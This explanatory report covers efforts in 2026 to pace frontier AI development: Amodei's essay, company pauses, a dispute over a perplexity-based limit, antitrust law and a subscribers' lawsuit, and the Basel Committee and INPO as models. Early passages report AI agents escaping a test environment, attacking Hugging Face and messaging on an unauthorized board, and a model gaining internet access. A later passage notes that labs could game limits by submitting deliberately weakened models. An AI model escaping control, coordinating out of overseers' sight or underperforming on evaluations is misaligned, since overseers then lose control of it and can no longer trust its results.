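On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next generation. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could move faster than developers' ability to understand and control what they build.

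The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

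Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objected that OpenAI had disabled its production safeguards for the test, and that Amodei did not explain how he had reached his forecast. This is a fair criticism of the forecast's dates, but it weakens the case for slowing down less, because that case only requires that dangerous abilities are growing faster than developers' control over them.

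Amodei also discussed what developers would do with the extra time. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
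2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

An advisory body might help with the second step. According to Holland & Knight, companies could agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software at a certain rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before anyone developed it further. They could also limit the computing power they use, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

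Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay on the day it appeared. Altman's post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduced, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk replied that "Dario is right". None of the three named a limit, a starting date or a way of checking compliance, so their endorsements set no terms that a company could be seen to break.

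Support among developers was also incomplete, since Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown three days later. The two most important governments did not help either. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump refused to support a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

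### What the companies did alone

OpenAI and Anthropic did hold back some work in 2026, but each made these decisions for itself.

| Date | Company | Decision | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
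| Late September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in alignment tests |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Paused general release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse needed work |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Began waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | An experiment in pacing |

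*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes the company's September pause, and Reuters reported the shelved release. All three of OpenAI's decisions followed a fault in its own models or containment. A company has good reasons to stop after losing control of a system, whatever its rivals are doing, so these pauses are weak evidence that the public calls changed anything. They show that a leading developer can stop for a week or two without falling far behind. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

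Anthropic's decisions look more like restraint, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes his hope that the company's steps would be useful to others. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and its rivals did not stop. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

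The companies' actions aligned most clearly on embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to them unilaterally, Altman followed within hours, and the White House accord then promoted similar steps. Each company could admit evaluators without a joint decision.

The evaluators' independence is open to question. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reported that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this work. It also pointed to personal and financial ties between Anthropic and METR, the research group Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies. An embedded evaluator, like the accord's auditors, risks losing its client by being strict, but it may notice a skipped test much sooner than an outsider would.

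### The November proposals and the argument over a yardstick

By the end of November Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and the government could block either step. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

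Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Their proposal comes closer to agreed restraint than anything in the September endorsements, and it requires a way to measure a model's capability.

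OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of N words and gives the actual words the probabilities p₁ to p_N. Its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

If the model gives each correct word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. At a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity, and a lab would have to show its safeguards before going below it.

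Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is probably the most serious. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, such as fixing a program, and can make it much more useful or dangerous without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its model this way and stay within the agreement. Labs would also have an incentive to game the limit by making their models look weak, for example by submitting versions they had deliberately made worse at prediction.

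The dispute may be partly about who would have to slow down. Any metric constrains some research strategies more than others, so each lab has a reason to prefer one that does not constrain its own. Kaplan's objections could be technically correct and also convenient for Anthropic. His decision to publish figures is encouraging because labs can test rival metrics against the same models. But as of early December, the two companies had not agreed on what to measure, let alone where to set a limit.

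### What US antitrust law forbids

An agreement to slow development would raise a legal problem even with a perfect yardstick. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains someone, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. They also require an agreement, so a company that delays a model for its own reasons does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals do the same.

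Courts judge an agreement in one of two ways. Some kinds, including price-fixing, dividing up markets and restricting output, are illegal per se. A plaintiff has to prove only that the companies made the agreement, and the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits. In a coordinated pause, rivals would promise one another to hold back new models, and Felstead warns that a court could treat this as a restriction on output.

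Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. If three labs built a shared test for dangerous capabilities and a competitor sued, the competitor would first have to show that the arrangement harmed competition, perhaps because the test excluded its models. The labs could reply that the test gives customers a reliable way to compare models. The competitor could still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have provided that comparison just as well.

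The leading case on whether safety can justify an agreement is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from competing on price for projects. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, badly designed structures that endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court did not deny that bad engineering is dangerous, but held that even the rule of reason does not allow a defense that competition itself is unreasonable.

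Labs would therefore need to defend a shared test and a shared delay quite differently. They can say that a test helps customers choose, which benefits competition. A delay works by reducing competition, and its benefit goes largely to people who aren't customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. That is possible, but a company relying on this argument would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' loss.

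### Standards and shared information

Courts usually apply the rule of reason to standard setting because common standards often help customers, but the process has to be fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a private fire-safety association would approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, was not immune from antitrust liability.

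The association could not order anyone to use steel, but many state and local governments routinely adopted its code as law. An AI advisory body may also want regulators to adopt its work, and under *Allied Tube* its members could be liable if they rig a recommendation against a rival. Cohere's complaint about a "cartel" of American labs would be much more dangerous to the planned standards authority if the founders wrote rules that only they could meet.

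The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying standards work and joint research by the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. But its protection for standards bodies does not cover the companies that take part in them. Holland & Knight considers the act only partial protection for agreements on the pace of development.

The legal risk of sharing information depends on what companies share. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered technical material such as signs of an attack and defensive measures. It did not cover prices, output or business plans. Warnings about jailbreaks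 closely resemble that technical material, but discussions of release dates, training budgets and unreleased capabilities come much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

Companies may already be avoiding some useful work for fear of antitrust scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Lawfare suggested that they may have feared regulators would scrutinize cooperation on unreleased models more closely. Testing before release gives developers more time to fix the problems found.

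### Why optional advice is safer than a pact

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models. They resume once someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares three versions of this scheme.

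| Version | How a pause happens | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate |
| Formal pact | The labs promise one another to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |

An advisory body that recommends a practice and lets each company decide whether to adopt it is closest to the voluntary version. Suppose the Frontier Model Forum published a brief recommending 30 days of outside testing. If Google adopted the recommendation because its own safety staff agreed with it, and would have done so whatever Meta decided, a plaintiff would struggle to show an agreement. The plaintiff could show one if Google and Meta had each promised in a meeting to adopt the recommendation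 on condition that the other did.

Restraint, however, often depends on this kind of mutual commitment and on learning quickly when a rival breaks it. A body that collects members' release plans and reports which members break the commitment also creates evidence of an agreement that a future plaintiff could use. Felstead concludes that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection all make a pause more effective and more legally dangerous.

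The word "advisory" doesn't remove this danger, because courts look at what the companies did. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that had used the same software to recommend room rates. The court found it plausible that the hotels had made an unlawful agreement, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The hotels allegedly knew their competitors were also supplying private data, and they largely followed the recommendations even when this seemed to be against their individual interests.

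If members of an AI body shared confidential release plans and then all accepted the same recommended delay, they could face a similar claim. The plaintiffs' case would be stronger if every member complied, or if there were proof that each gave up sales it could easily have made. An ordinary safety recommendation carries less legal risk, especially if the body publishes it, keeps release dates out of the discussion and lets members adopt it at different times or refuse it. Independent evaluators could also check each company without passing its plans to the others, though this would reassure rivals less than sharing the plans would.

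### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, also known as xAI). The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to one of the four services since 12 September, according to Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). They seek damages and a court order barring joint limits on the pace of development, computing power, training or release dates.

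The plaintiffs argue that the endorsements of 12 September completed an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly, which makes a subscription less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down alone. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the complaint's central claim, that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". That claim closely follows the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*, so the companies can't count on safety as a defense if the plaintiffs prove an agreement.

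Proving an agreement will be hard. The complaint relies mainly on public statements, as Stan noted in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Agreeing with a rival's essay is different from promising to carry it out, and the endorsements set no limit that a company could follow. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough by itself to get a case past its first stage. The companies' behavior also wasn't very similar. OpenAI paused after its own failures, while Anthropic announced its main delay more than two months after the suit began.

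The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July letter as evidence that coordination began earlier. But the letter asked the government to act, and competitors can generally lobby together for a law even if it would reduce competition. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption, ETV Bharat reported.

The plaintiffs also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. They sued six days after it was made, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. Two other rulings from the same period are discouraging for them. The Legal 500 reported that Judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default search engine deals had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search would otherwise have been available. In another California case, a federal judge dismissed ChatGPT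 subscribers' antitrust claim against Microsoft, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

The companies' location may also help them. Federal trial judges in California must follow the Ninth Circuit appeals court, which in 2025 upheld the dismissal of a case about Las Vegas hotels' pricing software. The Atlantic City ruling came from a different circuit. The two hotel cases involved somewhat different allegations and arguments, and neither settles how a court will treat a slowdown in AI.

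The suit could become much stronger if the plaintiffs obtained private messages in which executives discussed how long each would wait. The talks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already holding about a standards authority may have been lawful, and companies in many industries discuss safety with each other. But a judge who lets the case proceed would probably let the plaintiffs ask for records of those talks.

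No court had certified a class when Levine last updated *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026) on 3 October, and The Legal 500 described the case in early November without mentioning any ruling. Even a weak case can affect what companies do. Suppose 10 million subscribers had each lost $1 a month for a year. The loss would be $120 million and the trebled damages $360 million. If a general counsel put the chance of losing at only 5%, the expected cost of joining optional talks would still be $18 million plus legal fees.

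### Whether the companies need an exemption

In the September essay, Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem and wrote that the government should mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them, if necessary by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman was less worried, saying that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting to provide confidence in its safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

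The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Existing law allows companies to admit evaluators, publish test results and warn one another about attacks, so Altman was right that much of the work could begin. But an agreed limit on capabilities, such as the one Altman and Brockman proposed in November, would be legally risky without legislation or some other legal protection.

Officials were skeptical. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, meaning that large companies wanted protection from smaller ones. Il Foglio made a related criticism of embedded evaluators, arguing that a company that voluntarily accepts a costly practice gains an advantage if the state then imposes it on rivals less able to bear the cost.

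Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, also thought existing law was adequate. He offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern, but said on 17 September that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Later, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

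Most of the antitrust specialists questioned in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw some value in guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards under the pretext of safety. Another doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, because *Professional Engineers* arguably rules this out and because officials might then have to weigh every other social goal too.

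Guidance protects companies less than an exemption would. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. A court may find the letter persuasive, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Amodei's "narrow waiver" wouldn't bind them either if it came from an agency, because only Congress can create a new exemption from the statute. Such a waiver would not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

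Supervised talks are another possibility. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and propose structuring the safety talks instead, until Washington offers real leadership. Supervision could make it harder for a discussion of jailbreaks to drift into one about release dates, although an official's presence doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful.

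Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already provides a stronger form of supervision in US law. Companies that join a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government get a defense against antitrust suits if they follow the agreement's terms and the law's safeguards. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The government would have to tie an AI agreement to national defense or preparedness, which seems easier for an agreement to protect models from theft than for one to slow their development.

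The agencies have been slow to clarify the ordinary rules. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. No replacement had appeared by July, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Woodward said in September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 statement on cyber threats to cover AI. The Justice Department published a memo on 3 December, but Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026) describes it as advice on how companies should control their own use of AI and comply with existing law. No new guidance on safety agreements between rival developers seems to have appeared by early December.

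A statute could avoid most of these difficulties. Felstead argues that if the law required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, companies that obeyed it would plainly not be conspiring. Amodei's November outline takes a similar approach, and it would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate. An advisory body could still suggest the thresholds and tests, but the government would decide when all developers had to stop.

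## The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision

Banking has had a similar division of labor for about 50 years. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, drafts common safety rules for banks, and each member jurisdiction decides whether to turn them into law.

On paper, the Committee is very close to an advisory coordination body. The Basel Committee's *Charter* gives it no formal authority over its members, and its decisions "do not have legal force". The charter has no provision for fining or removing a member that ignores a standard. The members aren't rivals as companies are, but their countries' banks compete across borders, so a country can give its own banks an advantage by setting laxer rules.

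### Origin and working methods

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, an association of rich countries, set up the Committee at the end of 1974, after Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany and Franklin National Bank in the United States collapsed that year. According to the *History* published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee in Basel, the failures revealed how poorly authorities supervised banks' international business.

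The Committee began with the 1975 Concordat, which divided responsibility for a bank's foreign branches between supervisors in the home and host countries. This was fairly easy because both sides wanted the branches supervised and mainly had to agree on who would do what. In the 1980s the Committee turned to the much harder problem of capital.

The Committee has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, including China, and they cover about 90% of the world's banking assets. Each institution sends a senior official who should have the authority to make commitments on its behalf. The Committee usually meets three times a year. It normally gives the public 90 days to comment on a draft standard.

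Committee members first approve a standard by consensus, which gives the least willing member a strong position. Each jurisdiction then has to enact it through its own rule-making process. The standards are minimums, so a country that wanted a stricter text can still write stricter rules at home. Members promise in the charter to enact standards on schedule and to let the Committee review the results.

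### How the 1988 accord became law

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that belongs to its owners, such as shares and retained profits. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In the early 1980s, the Latin American debt crisis made the Committee worry that large international banks were holding less capital while taking greater risks.

The Committee responded with the Basel Capital Accord, which required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. Suppose a bank has $50 billion in business loans, $40 billion in home mortgages and $10 billion in bonds from rich countries' governments. The accord weighted these at 100%, 50% and 0%, so the bank's risk-weighted assets were 50 + 20 + 0, or $70 billion, and it needed at least $5.6 billion in capital.

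Capital rules restrain banks by limiting the risk-weighted assets they can hold for a given amount of capital. A bank with $7 billion in capital can support $87.5 billion of these assets at 8%, but only $70 billion at 10%. A country that demanded 10% while others stayed at 8% would force its banks to raise more capital or cut these assets by a fifth, and foreign banks could take the business they gave up. The Committee wanted to remove this competitive inequality as well as make banks safer.

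The accord moved quickly from draft to adoption. According to the Basel Committee's history, the Committee published a draft in December 1987, and the Group of Ten governors approved the final text in July 1988. Banks had until the end of 1992 to reach the 8% minimum capital ratio. In September 1993 the Committee confirmed that the Group of Ten's banks with substantial international business were meeting the requirement. Almost every other country with internationally active banks also adopted the accord.

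In January 1987, the United States and Britain announced a joint plan for capital rules, which helped the Committee by giving other countries a reason to negotiate a common rule. Otherwise, their banks might have faced rules in New York and London that those countries had no part in writing.

### The final Basel III package

The 1988 risk weights were crude because they treated a loan to a financially strong company the same as a loan to a weak one. From 1996 the Committee let banks use their own models to measure some risks, and Basel II, published in 2004, extended this approach. This made the rules more sensitive to risk but gave banks an opportunity to report less risk. During the financial crisis of 2007–09, many people stopped trusting banks' reported capital ratios. The Committee itself found a worrying degree of variation in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets.

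The Committee agreed on the first part of Basel III in 2010 and completed the package in December 2017. The final part includes an output floor, which limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. For example, if the standard method gives a bank $100 billion in risk-weighted assets and its own models give $50 billion, the bank must use at least 72.5% of the standard figure, or $72.5 billion, once countries have fully phased in the floor. With an 8% requirement, it needs $5.8 billion in capital instead of $4 billion.

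Members were supposed to apply the final rules from 1 January 2023, but three of the most important jurisdictions missed that date by years.

| Jurisdiction | Most of the package | Market risk rules for trading activities |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force since January 2025 | Parliament and Council still examining changes in August 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Due in January 2027 | Standard method due in January 2027, banks' own models in January 2028 |
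| United States | Not final in early December 2026 | Not final in early December 2026 |

Other members did better. According to the Basel Committee, the output floor and the revised credit risk rules were in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions by October 2025, but the market risk rules in only about 40%.

US regulators made their first proposal in July 2023, half a year late. It would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 20%, Asharq Al-Awsat's *باكستان ترفع الفائدة 50 نقطة أساس إلى 12 % لاحتواء مخاطر التضخم* reported, and it went beyond what the Committee had agreed. The proposal failed after banks, members of Congress and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026).

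The regulators tried again in March 2026 with proposals that would cut the core capital the largest banks must hold by up to 4.8%, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026). They did not set a date for banks to comply, as Bautzer and Wilkes noted in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year, Schroeder reported in *Bowman* (2026).

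Domestic politics seems to have affected US capital requirements far more than the international text did. The US went from planning to raise them by about 20% to planning to cut them by nearly 5%, while the Basel standard stayed the same. The BIS estimated from end-2024 data that the fully phased-in Basel package would raise large international banks' minimum requirement for Tier 1 capital (the higher-quality kind) by an average of only 1.4%, though the US and BIS figures measure slightly different things.

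The American delay also affected other jurisdictions. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's bank supervisor, postponed its rules on banks' own market risk models to see what other major trading centers did, explaining that it had to consider the UK's competitiveness. In August 2026 EU lawmakers were still considering changes to their market risk rules, according to Mondaq's *Daily FSR Update* (2026). Even small differences matter to banks. Market risk experts thought that several minor differences in the US proposal together gave banks a stronger incentive to use their own models, Wilkes reported in *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves* (2026).

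This is roughly how the repeated game in the opening section works. One large player held back, and others slowed down too. But the UK postponed only one part of the package, so a breach doesn't have to end cooperation.

### How members review one another

The Committee had no systematic way to check members' rules until 2012, when it created the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP). One part of the program tracks whether members have adopted each standard on time, using their own reports. The other is a peer review of what they adopted. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes the process:

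1. The jurisdiction compares its own rules with the Basel standard and submits the results.
2. A team of experts, mostly from other members' central banks and supervisors, checks the rules line by line. Two people look at each part.
3. The team estimates how much each deviation matters, using data from banks that normally hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets.
4. The jurisdiction sees the draft report and preliminary grades. It can comment and can still change its rules until a cut-off date.
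5. A separate review team checks the draft, and the full Committee approves it by consensus. The assessed jurisdiction can speak at the meeting but doesn't take part in the decision.
6. The Committee publishes the report, including the jurisdiction's response.

A review takes about a year. The team grades each component of the standard and then the jurisdiction as a whole.

| Grade | Effect of the deviations on financial stability or fair competition |
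|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the jurisdiction has not adopted the standard |

Until 2025 the third grade had the harsher name "materially non-compliant". Strict rules in one area can't make up for weak rules in another. The overall grade should be no more than one step above the worst component, though the team can depart from this for good reasons.

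The Committee's reviewers compare legal texts and don't check what banks actually do. They leave that to national supervisors, whose work the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess separately.

### Whether the grades changed members' rules

The Committee finished reviewing every member's capital rules in 2016. It says many jurisdictions brought their rules closer to the Basel standards during the reviews. The process encourages this, because a jurisdiction that corrects a fault before the cut-off date can get a better grade, and the published report lists the corrections.

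This is reasonable evidence that peer review changed some rules. But it comes from the body that ran the reviews, and some countries may have been planning the changes anyway. Because the final grades include the late corrections, they make members look more compliant than they were at the start.

The United States and the EU, the two largest jurisdictions, got the lowest grades. In December 2014 the Committee rated the United States "largely compliant" overall. Of 13 components, seven were compliant and four largely compliant, but the rules on securitization and the standard method for market risk were materially non-compliant, according to American Banker's *US mostly complying with Basel regime*. The EU's overall grade was "materially non-compliant", even though eight of its 14 components were fully compliant. All the other jurisdictions reviewed by then had received the top grade, according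 to Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*.

One possible explanation is that smaller members have more to lose from a bad grade, because foreign investors and supervisors may then doubt their banks. The EU and the US can ignore a poor grade more easily. If so, peer pressure works least well on the members whose banks matter most. The EU and US rules may also have been more complicated to align.

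The EU did promise to move closer to the standards, and the Committee welcomed this in its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union*, but follow-up has been slow. Japan received a second review of its capital rules in 2016, while the Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025) lists no second review for the EU, only self-reports on its progress in March 2016 and March 2017. The Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025) puts the next review of how EU rules weight risk in the second quarter of 2029, more than 14 years after the 2014 grade.

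The penalty for lateness is also mild. A jurisdiction that still hasn't published its final risk-weight rules on 1 January 2028, five years after it was supposed to be applying them, will get a temporary grade of non-compliant. Because laws are public, members know almost at once when rules are missing, as the American ones are, but they can do little about it.

### Compliance and the safety of banks

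Although no treaty backs the Committee, its members have mostly complied with its standards, though often late and with exceptions. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* describes the Committee as a powerful source of informal law, because member and non-member countries have widely adopted its standards. The 1988 accord is the clearest success, because the Committee confirmed that banks had reached the required ratio, not just that countries had passed laws.

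It is hard to tell how much safer the standards have made banks. The BIS reported that large international banks had an average core capital ratio of 14.3% in December 2024. Basel III requires 4.5%, or 7% with its standard buffer, and more for the most important banks. More capital helps a bank survive losses, but investors and national regulators would probably have demanded more of it after the 2007–09 crisis even without Basel III. Researchers also have few good comparison groups, because nearly every country with large international banks adopted some version of the rules.

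The ratios can also mislead. European banks had lower Tier 1 ratios than American banks from 2011 to 2014 but now have higher ones, despite the EU's poor grade. European banks may be safer than the grade suggested, or laxer methods of weighting risk may make their ratios look better, since a bank can raise its ratio by reporting lower risk-weighted assets.

The standards have not prevented every crisis. Banks entered the 2007–09 crisis with too much debt and too little ready cash, according to the Committee's own history, and Basel II had done too little about either. A common measure can also only protect against the risks it covers. Credit Suisse reported a core capital ratio of about 14% at the end of 2022, but UBS had to rescue it the following March after customers withdrew their money. The Committee has probably still made banks safer on balance.

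### What carries over to AI companies

The main difference is that the Committee's members are public authorities. Once the UK has enacted a Basel rule, British banks have to obey it, and the PRA can inspect them and punish them if they don't. An AI company that accepts a recommendation from the Frontier Model Forum binds only itself, supervises its own compliance, and can usually change its mind.

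Reviewers in the Basel Committee's Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) generally expect members to put the standards into binding rules that courts would uphold and that will stay in force for the foreseeable future. A voluntary safety framework would fail this test, and even under California's SB 53 a developer can weaken its own framework. Public authorities can also agree on rules that restrict lending without the antitrust risk that rival companies would face if they agreed to delay their models.

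The Committee's record probably overstates what the same method would achieve among companies. Its members are governments, yet the United States took more than three years after the agreed date to get close to a final rule, and companies could abandon an agreement much faster.

Some of the Committee's methods could still be useful. The 1988 accord set a numerical target and a deadline, so in 1993 the Committee could state whether banks had met it. It couldn't have judged a requirement for "adequate testing" so clearly. AI companies don't yet have an equally good measure, as the argument over perplexity showed, and the Committee's experience suggests that they would soon find ways to make their results look better on any measure they chose. The output floor is a possible remedy. For example, a developer could use its own safety tests, but it couldn't rate a model's danger more than a set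 amount below the estimate from a common test.

Peer review may be the easiest method to copy. A team from several companies could compare each Forum member's safety framework with the Forum's 2024 brief on such frameworks, let the company correct omissions, and then publish a grade with the company's reply. This would cost little, and the reviewers wouldn't need to discuss release dates or see confidential plans. It would also provide the public comparison among members that the Forum's reports lack.

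Competitors might grade one another too harshly or, perhaps more likely, too kindly. Including outside experts would help with both problems. The reviews would also have to be much faster than the Committee's, because a company could easily replace its framework in the year an RCAP review takes.

Reviewing companies' frameworks wouldn't show whether the companies follow them. The Committee can leave checking compliance to national supervisors who have the power to examine banks. An AI body would need someone else to check, such as embedded evaluators.

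## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Nuclear utilities in the United States check one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that they founded in 1979 and still fund. INPO's inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, go into control rooms and watch people work. The Basel Committee's reviewers, by contrast, only compare legal texts.

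INPO can't fine a utility or close a reactor. It can suspend a member, which gives it slightly more power than an advisory coordination body has, but much of its influence comes from a government regulator and an insurance company.

### Shared fate after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut back the water. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

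A presidential commission investigated the accident and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying the regulator. The utilities created INPO that December. Rees's 1994 study *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over 100 interviews, describes safety before the accident as appalling and credits INPO with much of the change that followed.

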